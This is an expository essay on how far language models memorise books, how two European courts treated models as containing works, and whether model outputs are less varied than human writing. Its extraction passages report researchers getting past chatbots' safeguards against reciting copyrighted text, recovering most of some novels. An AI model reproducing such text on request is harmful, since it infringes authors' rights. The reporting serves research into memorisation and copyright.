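Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most. Its coverage was about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49 per cent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and about 12.5 per cent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. It had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. But most of the 200 books had less than 2 per cent coverage. One of them was *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which had less than 0.4 per cent in every model.

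The average conceals these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. A company could cite that figure to show that memorisation is rare, but it badly understates how much of *The Alchemist* the model had memorised.

Two checks suggest that the method detects memorisation rather than lucky guesses. When run on books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended, it found only copyright notices and popular quotations. The second check used Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce only widely copied passages that Ta-Nehisi Coates quotes in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as lines from the King James Bible.

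Cooper and colleagues then generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from its first few words. Most of the differences were in formatting. The result contradicts, for this book, Ted Chiang's claim that a user who wants an exact sequence of words will not find it, although the team stress that the book is an extreme case.

Commercial chatbots' safeguards against reciting copyrighted text do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen books on four systems in August and September 2025. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more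 than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score partly reflects its safeguards, and further tests recovered more. The team mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, yet most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. The team recovered none of Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War* from any system.

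*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) later reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books, and that the share rose with a book's popularity (a correlation of 0.70 across 81 books). *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) rejects the 85 to 90 per cent figure because it counts any run of five matching words. In 24 of the 243 results in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the claimed coverage was 20 to 51 per cent, but no matching run was longer than 20 words. Cooper led or co-wrote the studies that use rival measures, but the objection is sound because five words in a row are often guessable. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real.

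### Why famous books keep their wording

Repetition appears to be the main cause, and the training objective suggests why. Suppose that storing a passage takes 200 bits of a model's capacity and reduces prediction error by 200 bits each time the passage occurs. Each bit of capacity then reduces the total error by one bit if the passage occurs once in the corpus, and by a thousand bits if it occurs a thousand times. Grammar and common turns of phrase help predict millions of passages, so storing them reduces error the most for the capacity used. Training does not explicitly allocate capacity this way, but it tends toward the same result because a repeated passage adjusts the parameters each time it occurs.

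Developers remove duplicates, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, but a famous book also circulates in other editions, study guides and quotations. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested came from different companies, yet all had memorised the same two passages of the novel *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines quoted all over the web. A model can reproduce such lines without having trained on the book.

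Nobody outside the companies can count how often a book occurs in most corpora, so researchers use popularity as a stand-in. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested 32 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They gave passages of 500 tokens to a version of Llama 3.1 70B and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the real ones, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* 0.91. Books with more ratings on the reading site Goodreads tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.5.

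At the other end of the scale, *Rosin the Beau*, with two ratings, and *Science and Medieval Thought*, with none, scored about as low as books that Project Gutenberg added after the model's training data had been collected. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the model had trained on these two books and kept nothing or had never trained on them, though the result is the same for someone trying to retrieve the text.

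Model size also affects how much of a book can be extracted, but mostly for well-known books. The table shows the percentage of each of two books that Cooper and colleagues could extract from three models, this time counting only passages with an extraction probability of at least one in a hundred. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
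|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 0.4 |

The number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. The two Llama models are close in size, so most of the jump between them must come from something else, such as the training data or the length of training. Developers' choices also affected how much of *The Alchemist* models memorised. Two other companies' models of about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 4 and 6 per cent of it. Cooper and colleagues say researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some passages and not others.

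This evidence suggests that premise 3, the claim that a model loses a book's peculiar features and its source, is truer of some books than others. In some models the claim is false of *Harry Potter*, whose peculiar features include its exact sentences. It is much closer to true of a book like Edith Marrow's *The Saltmarsh Road*, the invented novel of 1894. If one copy of it went through training, page 143 would have adjusted the parameters slightly, once or a few times, and mainly towards patterns it shares with other Victorian fiction.

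The trace may still be specific to the book. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from books in its training data with those it gave to passages from similar books outside that data. The probabilities for the outside passages were so low that one in 10²⁰ was enough to show that the model had memorised a training passage. Nobody could extract such a passage by asking for it, however many times they tried. So the critics are right that readers will not find most obscure books in a model's output, but training may still have left traces of those books in the model.

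### What a model can tell readers about a book it cannot quote

A model can often name a book's title and author while failing to recall details from its text. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with passages from 20 English novels in ten languages. The researchers machine-translated the passages into six of those languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which the books had never been published, so a model could not have memorised the wording. GPT-4o still named the correct title and author 69 per cent of the time. When the researchers blanked out a character's name and asked for it, the model was right only 6 per cent of the time.

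For well-known books, then, the link between a passage and its author can survive without the original wording, even though most training windows, as with Marrow's novel, do not contain the author's name. This weakens the provenance half of premise 3. A chatbot may still not name the author unless asked. Also, all twenty novels had been successful enough to be translated into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, so the result may not hold for little-read books.

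A model can also retain a book's plot without its wording. Ahmed and colleagues extracted none of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, but the text the model wrote instead kept his characters' names and described the same deadly encounter in the forest. They looked at such text only informally and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

A model's knowledge of a book may come from sources other than the book itself. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could summarise well-known books without access to the text or the internet. An accurate summary would not show that a model had learned the plot from the novel, since it could have learned it from reviews, study guides and adaptations, though little-read novels have few of these.

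Models can also misrepresent obscure books, a problem that the word "erasure" does not suggest. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked about rare topics frequently give fluent but false answers instead of expressing uncertainty. A reader who asks about *The Saltmarsh Road* might therefore get a plausible plot that Marrow never wrote. This is arguably worse for Marrow than no answer, because the reader has no reason to look for the real plot.

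Ideas and plot devices are more likely to survive than sentences, because other writers can reuse them, which repeats them in the corpus. But an idea that survives because fifty later novelists borrowed it from Marrow is no longer tied to her name. Style is harder to test, and whether a model can write like a particular author is a separate question from whether it can recite her work.

### Two courts on whether a work is "in" a model

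Authors who sue over memorisation object that too much of their work has survived, which is the opposite of the critics' complaint. In November 2025, two European courts, ruling a week apart, disagreed on whether a model contains the works it was trained on.

The music rights society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November the court largely found for GEMA. It was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and it held that such memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI had therefore infringed both by storing the lyrics in the models' parameters and by displaying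 them.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that she accepted that training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's parameters, but in her view the parameters held only learned patterns and features and had never stored the pictures.

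The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the facts differed. Lyrics are short and fans copy them onto many websites, so they are the kind of text that models memorise. The London judge had no comparable finding that the model stored Getty's photographs. Models memorise some works and not others, so both courts can be right about what the models before them contained.

Getty still argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it stores no copies, because making it involved copying. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. A win might have limited effect because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, only the downloadable version of the model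 enters the United Kingdom, while the web version runs on servers abroad.

The Munich ruling is not final either. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to MME (2026). The ruling covers only the nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues draw a similar lesson for the United States, where authors tend to describe models as giant copying machines and companies describe them as collections of statistical correlations. The team's results suggest that Llama 3.1 70B could count as a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, but not of most of the books they tested. They conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each author would have to show what a particular model had kept of their book.

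Copyright of this kind helps only authors whose words survive in the model, not a novelist whose book left only a faint trace or whose name is no longer linked to her work. GEMA's claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong source or in the wrong form was the part of its case closest to a complaint about provenance, and the Munich court dismissed it.

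## Are models' outputs less varied than the texts they learned from?

On most tasks where researchers have compared models with people, the models' outputs vary less than what people write. The size of the difference is harder to establish, because researchers seldom have the training corpus to compare with, and the best-known study collected no human answers. A model's ability to recite books is a poor guide to how varied its own writing is. A model that can't quote any of a thousand novels might still write stories that differ from one another as much as those novels do.

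### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs human texts from the corpus, model outputs for the same task, an attribute to measure in both, and a measure of how widely that attribute is spread. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, turned this into a definition. A model shows *generative monoculture*, or narrowing, on a task when

Dispersion(h(x) | x drawn from P_gen) < Dispersion(h(x) | x drawn from P_src)

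Here P_src is the distribution of human texts for the task in the training data, and P_gen is the distribution of the model's outputs. The function h picks out an attribute, such as whether a review is favourable. Dispersion can be any measure of spread.

One common measure is entropy. Suppose ten readers review *The Saltmarsh Road*, Edith Marrow's invented novel, and six of them like it. The entropy of their opinions is

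−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

If a model writes ten reviews and nine are favourable, the entropy is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the model's reviews are narrower. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an "effective number" of opinions, which is easier to picture. It is 1.96 for the readers and 1.38 for the model, and it would be exactly 1 if all ten reviews agreed.

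Whether models' outputs are less varied depends on which attribute is compared and how variety is measured. Ten reviews might all be favourable yet praise ten different things, so they would vary in subject matter but not in sentiment. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to survey questions about travel destinations. People's sentence completions had the highest entropy of any group, but only average variety on a measure based on the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. The most common words largely determine that second measure, and people often named the same popular places even though they used a broad vocabulary.

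Whether less variety is a loss depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that a question about the capital of France has one correct answer, so any variation is an error, whereas a request for story ideas calls for as many different answers as possible.

Few developers publish their training corpora, so researchers usually compare a model's output with new human writing, web pages or a base model's output instead, and the choice affects what a result means. If a chatbot's answers vary less than its base model's, post-training has narrowed them, however varied the corpus was. A comparison with people's answers to the same task can show that readers get less variety from the chatbot than they would from people, but not that the chatbot's answers vary less than its corpus, because the corpus may also have been less varied than those people's answers.

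### Book reviews

Wu and colleagues came close to the full test. They collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books, then had five models write up to ten reviews of every book. A classifier marked each review as positive (1) or negative (0), and the team averaged the marks for each book. The table shows the percentage of books with an average above 0.95. For a book with ten reviews, that means all ten were positive. The model figures come from a prompt that simply asked for a personalised review of the book.

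| Source of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 (base model) | 5.9 |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 trained further on example answers) | 44.7 |
| Llama 2-chat (Llama 2 after full post-training) | 82.1 |
| GPT-4 | 100 |

The assistants praised nearly everything. The base model came close to the human reviewers, which fits Cosma Shalizi's point about what the training objective rewards.

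The classifier was right 91.3 per cent of the time on a standard test. At that rate, it would misread at least one review in about 60 per cent of sets of ten positive reviews. Allowing for these errors would raise the Goodreads figure to roughly 7 per cent, which hardly changes the contrast with GPT-4.

A bigger reservation is that the human reviews only approximate the training data. Wu and colleagues had to make an educated guess that the models had trained on Goodreads. They also kept only reviews of 300 to 700 words, whose writers may be more critical than people who leave a line of praise. And Goodreads reviewers have usually read the book, while a model may have too little information about it to criticize it. That might explain some of the models' praise, but not the gap between Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat, which were pretrained on the same corpus.

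Llama 2-chat's reviews of a given book also covered fewer topics than the human reviews did, and a group of topics with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" came up much less often. Asking the model to write as a particular person helped somewhat, cutting the share of books it uniformly praised from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent. Raising the temperature did not close the gap, and at a setting of 1.5 up to six in ten reviews were too garbled to use.

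The same team found a narrowing in programming that most people would welcome. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved a hundred easy competition problems with a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers did. Their programs were also correct more than twice as often as the human ones and ran faster. This resembles the chess model that outplayed the people it learned from by leaving out their individual mistakes.

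### Stories and school exercises

Fiction has no correct answer, so a loss of variety is harder to defend there. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on request, with four human stories for each. They chose stories posted within fifteen minutes of each other, so that one writer was unlikely to have copied another. Ten models then wrote stories for the same prompts. In each trial, a judge saw a reference story and two candidates, and picked the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the reference.

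In each comparison, only one of the two candidates came from the same source as the reference story. The judge would pick that candidate half the time if stories from one source were no more alike than any others. It did so 80 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the larger models, but 30.8 per cent of the time for people, so it usually judged a human story to be closer to a model's story than to another person's.

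D K and Hatzel suggest that this happens because models converge on a generic "mean" narrative. The centre of a circle is likewise closer to every point on the rim than most of those points are to one another. Ted Chiang's remark about averages makes some sense here, because a plot, unlike a letter, can lie in the middle of a range.

Software judged the stories in this test by breaking each one down into themes, actions and outcomes and comparing the results. It agreed with human annotators on 82 per cent of a sample of 100 trials, while the annotators agreed with one another on 86 per cent. The annotators' judgments showed the same pattern, although only eleven of their trials compared a human story and a model's story against a human reference.

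Stories by different models also resembled one another, which counts against the objection that the test unfairly compares a single writer, the model, with a forum of many. When the reference was a model's story, the judge preferred a human candidate to a model's only 9 to 17 per cent of the time. But because the test compares the models' stories with other human writing, it cannot show how far they depart from the fiction in the models' corpora.

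*Echoes in AI* (2025) also used stories from a writing forum, along with plot summaries from Wikipedia, and measured how often a plot element recurs when a model continues the same story several times. Elements that the models rarely or never produced were significantly more common in human stories than in stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3. But this measure favours human stories because it counts an element as unusual when models seldom write it, so a human story could score highly by using a device that is rare in models' stories but common in other human ones. The study is therefore better evidence that models repeat their own plots than that human plots are varied.

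Studies of original wording have produced conflicting results. D K and Hatzel cite one in which professional authors scored 66.2 per cent higher than models on the novelty of their word sequences, and another in which post-training raised models' novelty above the human average. Neither result is direct evidence about variety, because ten stories could all use original phrases and still share a plot.

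The pattern extends to school exercises. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared the output of six models with mathematics problems and essay feedback written by people. The models' problems were 41 to 112 per cent more similar to one another than the human-written ones were, as measured by embedding similarity, which scores how close texts are in meaning by comparing lists of numbers that represent them. About 96 per cent of the models' problems asked students to compute or construct something, and fewer than 1 per cent asked them to analyse. In the essay feedback, corrections made up 56 per cent of the models' comments and 25 per cent of the human ones.

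### One-word answers

Longer texts can differ in so many ways that any single score for their variety is open to dispute. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided this problem by asking for one word at a time. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent of those about tools. When he asked the models simply to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

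Parikh compared the models' answers with published surveys in which American undergraduates, around 2004, listed as many members of a category as they could. He used only the first item on each list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Only 31 per cent of students listed "oak" first. Fourteen per cent named "orange" as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

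Writing a list is a different task from giving one answer, and students at American universities are a narrow group. Parikh expects a broader population to vary more. The students' narrowness is obvious in one of the two exceptions, where 66 per cent of them named the United States as a country and the models almost never did. Counting each model as one voter, to match one student, did not make the models' answers look more varied. In the 14 categories with full survey data, the effective number of different answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

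Parikh also made a rough comparison with written English as a whole. A program that chose among the models' own answers in proportion to how common each word is would pick the models' most frequent answer 12 per cent of the time on average. The models gave it 63 per cent of the time, so word frequency alone does not explain the difference. But word counts are a poor measure of how often a corpus uses a word as an answer to a particular question. Counts for "orange" include the colour as well as the fruit, and there is no count of how often writers choose an oak when they need a tree.

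### Claims compared with a web search

For factual subjects, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used web pages as the baseline. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then calculated the effective number of distinct claims on each topic by converting entropy as in the example of Marrow's reviews.

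The team had to correct for sample size because a source with many rare claims takes more answers to cover, so a fixed number of answers makes it look less varied than it is. They estimated how much of its source's range each sample had captured, then trimmed the more complete samples until they were only as complete as the least complete sample from any model.

The claims in every model's output were less varied than those in the top 40 pages of a Google search for the topic's name. GPT-5 came nearest, with an effective 2,621 claims per topic against 3,110 for the search. The search figure is 18.7 per cent higher, and Wright and colleagues regard that gap as a minimum because their sample of web pages was often less complete than their samples from the models. Adding retrieved web pages to the request narrowed the gap. Web pages make up most of a typical corpus, so this baseline is more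 like the training data than forum stories or student surveys are. But it isn't the corpus itself, and because the search was run on 1 January 2026, models may have written some of the pages.

The team also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and there was no significant difference for the other three. All the requests were in English, which probably explains some of this. Still, people who ask in English about another country's history tend to get the version written in English.

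Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with the range of valid answers. They found that leading models often return to a small set of standard answers when many others would be correct. Their baseline includes answers that few people would give, so the comparison can show that a model leaves out valid answers but not that people would have included them.

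### Which topics lose ground

A single score for variety does not show what has gone missing. To find out, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis. They used 64 wordings with 50 answers each and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Post-trained models brought up renewable energy far more often than base models and were less likely to mention social and political approaches or alternative economic systems.

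Peter and colleagues say that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models. That figure is an odds ratio, estimated at 44.7, and is easy to misread as a ratio of frequencies. If a base model mentions renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 44.7 gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent of answers, which is between four and five times as often.

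The direction of change can vary between models. Nuclear energy, for example, became less prominent after post-training in the eight families, but it appeared often in the outputs of the low-cost versions of leading commercial models. Alternative economic systems appeared even less often in those commercial models' outputs than in the others'. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-training shifted outputs towards universal basic income and worker retraining and away from reform of landlords' conduct and of pensions.

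The study compares post-trained models with their base models, so it doesn't measure how far outputs depart from the corpus. The team argue that this understates the loss, because a base model has already compressed its corpus. The book reviews fit that argument, since base Llama 2 was slightly more uniform than the Goodreads reviewers. But the prompts asked for one sentence on the best concrete solution, and an assistant that keeps to such a request will leave out broad social change more often than a base model that rambles. Some of the measured narrowing may therefore come from assistants following instructions more closely.

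### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the study that made this subject widely known, has the weakest baseline. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79 per cent of cases the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

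DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several of the same phrases in advertising copy for phone cases. Two other models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both came from the Qwen family. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

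They did not collect human answers to these requests. For reference, they used pairs of model answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. They describe this reference as a guide to the scale, "not a matched baseline".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the time metaphors, the similarity threshold and the proposed remedy. They put the request about time to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, "sculptor" in 18.4, "pickpocket" in 16.4 and "weaver" in 13.6, along with many rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

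Jiang and colleagues also shared answers from 43 of their original models. The word "river" appeared in 90.2 per cent of these answers, and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The two clusters seem to have come partly from the chart, which reduced the data to two dimensions. A chart of this kind captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the newer answers. The choice of time as a subject also favoured the original argument, because on most measures answers about time were among the least varied across twelve topics, which included love, food and the internet.

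The concentration is at least as strong after this correction. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, "river" had 85.1 per cent, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, fewer than two equal clusters would give. Much of the variety came from five models that tended to offer several options. The correction does change the outlook for a remedy, because the rarer metaphors already appear in answers to an ordinary request, and rewording the request might bring out more of them.

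Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the threshold of 0.8. Any two sensible answers to one request share a language, a topic and a rough length, all of which raise their similarity score. A better baseline would be pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The team identified such pairs among the original models' answers, and they typically scored about 0.7. The share that passed 0.8 was 20 per cent when a model labelled the ideas and 32 per cent when software grouped the answers by their embeddings. So a score above the threshold does not show that two answers make the same point.

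Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reached a similar conclusion from human ratings. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers from the Hivemind data. The embedding score for whole answers correlated at only 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences. The embedding score was not significantly related to the answers' similarity in form. One pair had an embedding score of 0.852, but the annotators rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

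The lack of human answers is harder to fix. "Time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that uses it constantly might be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests through a crowdsourcing service, but they discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's surveys avoid this problem because they predate chatbots. They show that people favor particular answers much less strongly than the models do, at least for trees and fruit, but the same may not hold for metaphors.

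Jiang and colleagues also tested a method of choosing tokens designed to increase variety, and found that answers stayed alike. In one version of their paper they conclude that the remedy has to come from training, but in another they call training only one component of a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a single failed method proves little, especially when its inventors' own data show no gain in variety. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor requests, and all five raised measured diversity. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how many dimensions the answers spread across. Among the answers that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent.

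The gain may be smaller than it sounds. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The labelling model also left many more answers unclassified than before, and the team did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

Two findings hold despite the critique. A method that uses no embeddings shows that models overwhelmingly favour one metaphor for time. Answers to the same request also passed the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured is not just a side effect of answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, close to the original result. But people's answers would repeat ideas too, and the Hivemind data include no human answers for comparison, so they cannot show that models repeat themselves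 more than people do. The evidence for that comes from the stories, the school exercises and the one-word answers.

### Whether newer models vary less

Studies of successive models seem to contradict one another. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims had risen since late 2022 in three of the four model families they tested, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Parikh found that one-word answers had become more conventional in four of six major model lines, including GPT and Gemini, but less conventional in several of the newest Claude models.

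Qiu and colleagues help explain the disagreement by separating similarity among a single model's answers from similarity between models. They measured 25 features, from vocabulary to the use of lists, in the answers that five families of models released between 2024 and 2026 gave to 279 open-ended requests. By late 2026, a model's answers to the same request had grown more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly. Differences between models had grown on 14 of the 21 features that changed significantly in that comparison.

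How close two models look depends heavily on the feature. The team compared the average distance between answers from different models with the distance within one model and the distance between random answers:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

A value of 1 means that two models' answers to a request differ no more than one model's repeated answers do, and 0 means that they are as far apart as random answers. The models made broadly similar points in different words. The value was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91, for the embedding score, but 0.34 for overlap in exact wording and only about 0.1 for the way answers open and close.

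Qiu and colleagues collected no human answers, so their figures cannot show whether any model has moved closer to the range of human writing. They also repeated each request unchanged, whereas Wright and colleagues varied the wording 200 ways. Both trends can therefore be real. A reader who asks a recent model many different questions about the Berlin Wall may learn more than she would have from an older one, even though a thousand readers who ask the same question get more similar answers than before.

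## At what stage is the variety lost?

Most of the loss happens in post-training, and the settings that control how a model picks each token add to it. Training on the corpus itself, which critics usually blame, does not reward a model for averaging its sources, though it may create tendencies that post-training strengthens.

### Why prediction does not average

Suppose half of the metaphors for time in a corpus compare it to a river, and fifty others, such as a thief, a weaver and a tide, account for 1 per cent each. For simplicity, treat each metaphor as a single token. If p(y) is a metaphor's share of the corpus and q(y) is the probability that the model gives it, the model's average loss in bits is

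L(q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

Training on the corpus tries to make this number small. A model that matches the corpus exactly has a loss of

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 50 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 3.82 bits

No model can do better, because the extra loss from using any other probabilities is

L(q) − L(p) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. A model that gave "river" 98 per cent and shared the other 2 per cent among the fifty rare metaphors would have a loss of about 5.7 bits. An ideal learner therefore keeps every rare metaphor at its true rate, as Shalizi's point about proper scoring rules implies.

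Pooling many books does not by itself remove their variety. If one novelist always calls time a thief and another always calls it a weaver, the best model trained equally on both gives each metaphor a probability of one half rather than blending them. Measured by entropy, a pooled corpus is always at least as varied as its sources are on average. Pooling does remove the record of which novelist used which metaphor, unless the preceding passage contains the novelist's name or some other clue. The argument that training averages books together therefore describes the loss of provenance better than the loss of distinctive features.

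*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that real models, unlike an ideal learner, can produce outputs that are more alike or more varied than the texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. In the comparison of book reviews, the base model's reviews were only slightly more uniform than the human ones. Even an ideal learner would reproduce whatever mixture the quality filters left, so if the filters had removed most of the thieves and weavers, it would produce mostly rivers.

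### Temperature and truncation

When a model writes, software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and it usually adjusts them first. A temperature of T turns each probability into

p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the software squares every probability and rescales the results, so "river" gets

0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) = 0.25 / 0.255 ≈ 98 per cent

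The frequency of each of the other metaphors falls from one in a hundred to about one in 2,550. The effective number of metaphors, calculated from entropy as it was for the reviews of Edith Marrow's novel, drops from 14.1 to 1.2.

Truncation removes the least likely tokens altogether. In the common version called top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps only as many as it needs to reach a set share of the total. If that share is 90 per cent, it keeps "river" and forty of the rare metaphors and drops the other ten. (The rare metaphors are all equally likely here, so which ten it drops is arbitrary.) After rescaling, "river" has only 56 per cent of the probability, and the effective number of metaphors is 10.2. But no number of requests will produce the missing ten, whereas at a temperature of 0.5 enough requests would eventually produce all fifty.

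Developers have good reasons for using these settings, since a model's least likely tokens include mistakes as well as fresh metaphors. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that higher temperature is only weakly related to how novel a text seems to readers or judges, and more strongly related to incoherence.

Sampling settings have a moderate effect on real metaphors. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a small model to write metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, then varied the settings. The favourite comparison for each topic made up an average of 30 per cent of the answers without truncation, 39 per cent with truncation at 90 per cent, and 48 per cent with truncation at 70 per cent. The favourite itself changed in only one case, for hope. The settings therefore make a favourite more dominant but rarely determine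 what it is. Because they don't change the model's parameters, anyone who controls the settings can reverse the effect.

### What happens when raters reward the familiar

Reward training does change the parameters. Developers first build a score, r(y), that predicts how much raters will like an answer y. They then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. If p_ref stands for the starting model's probabilities and β for the strength of the penalty, training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

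Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The solution is

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If raters like all 51 metaphors equally, the exponential is the same for each one and the best model is the starting model. Reward training as such need not cost any variety.

Now suppose that raters prefer what is familiar, so that r(y) = α log p_ref(y), with α measuring the strength of the preference. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, and the solution becomes

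p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula again, with T = β/(α + β). When α equals β, the temperature is 0.5 and "river" rises to 98 per cent. A weaker penalty makes the exponent larger, so even a slight preference can produce nearly identical outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related but more general argument that under common settings, including a weak penalty, the distribution that training aims at is itself concentrated. Outputs can then be narrow even if training works perfectly. If raters instead mildly preferred the unusual, with α = −β/2, "river" would fall to 12 per cent.

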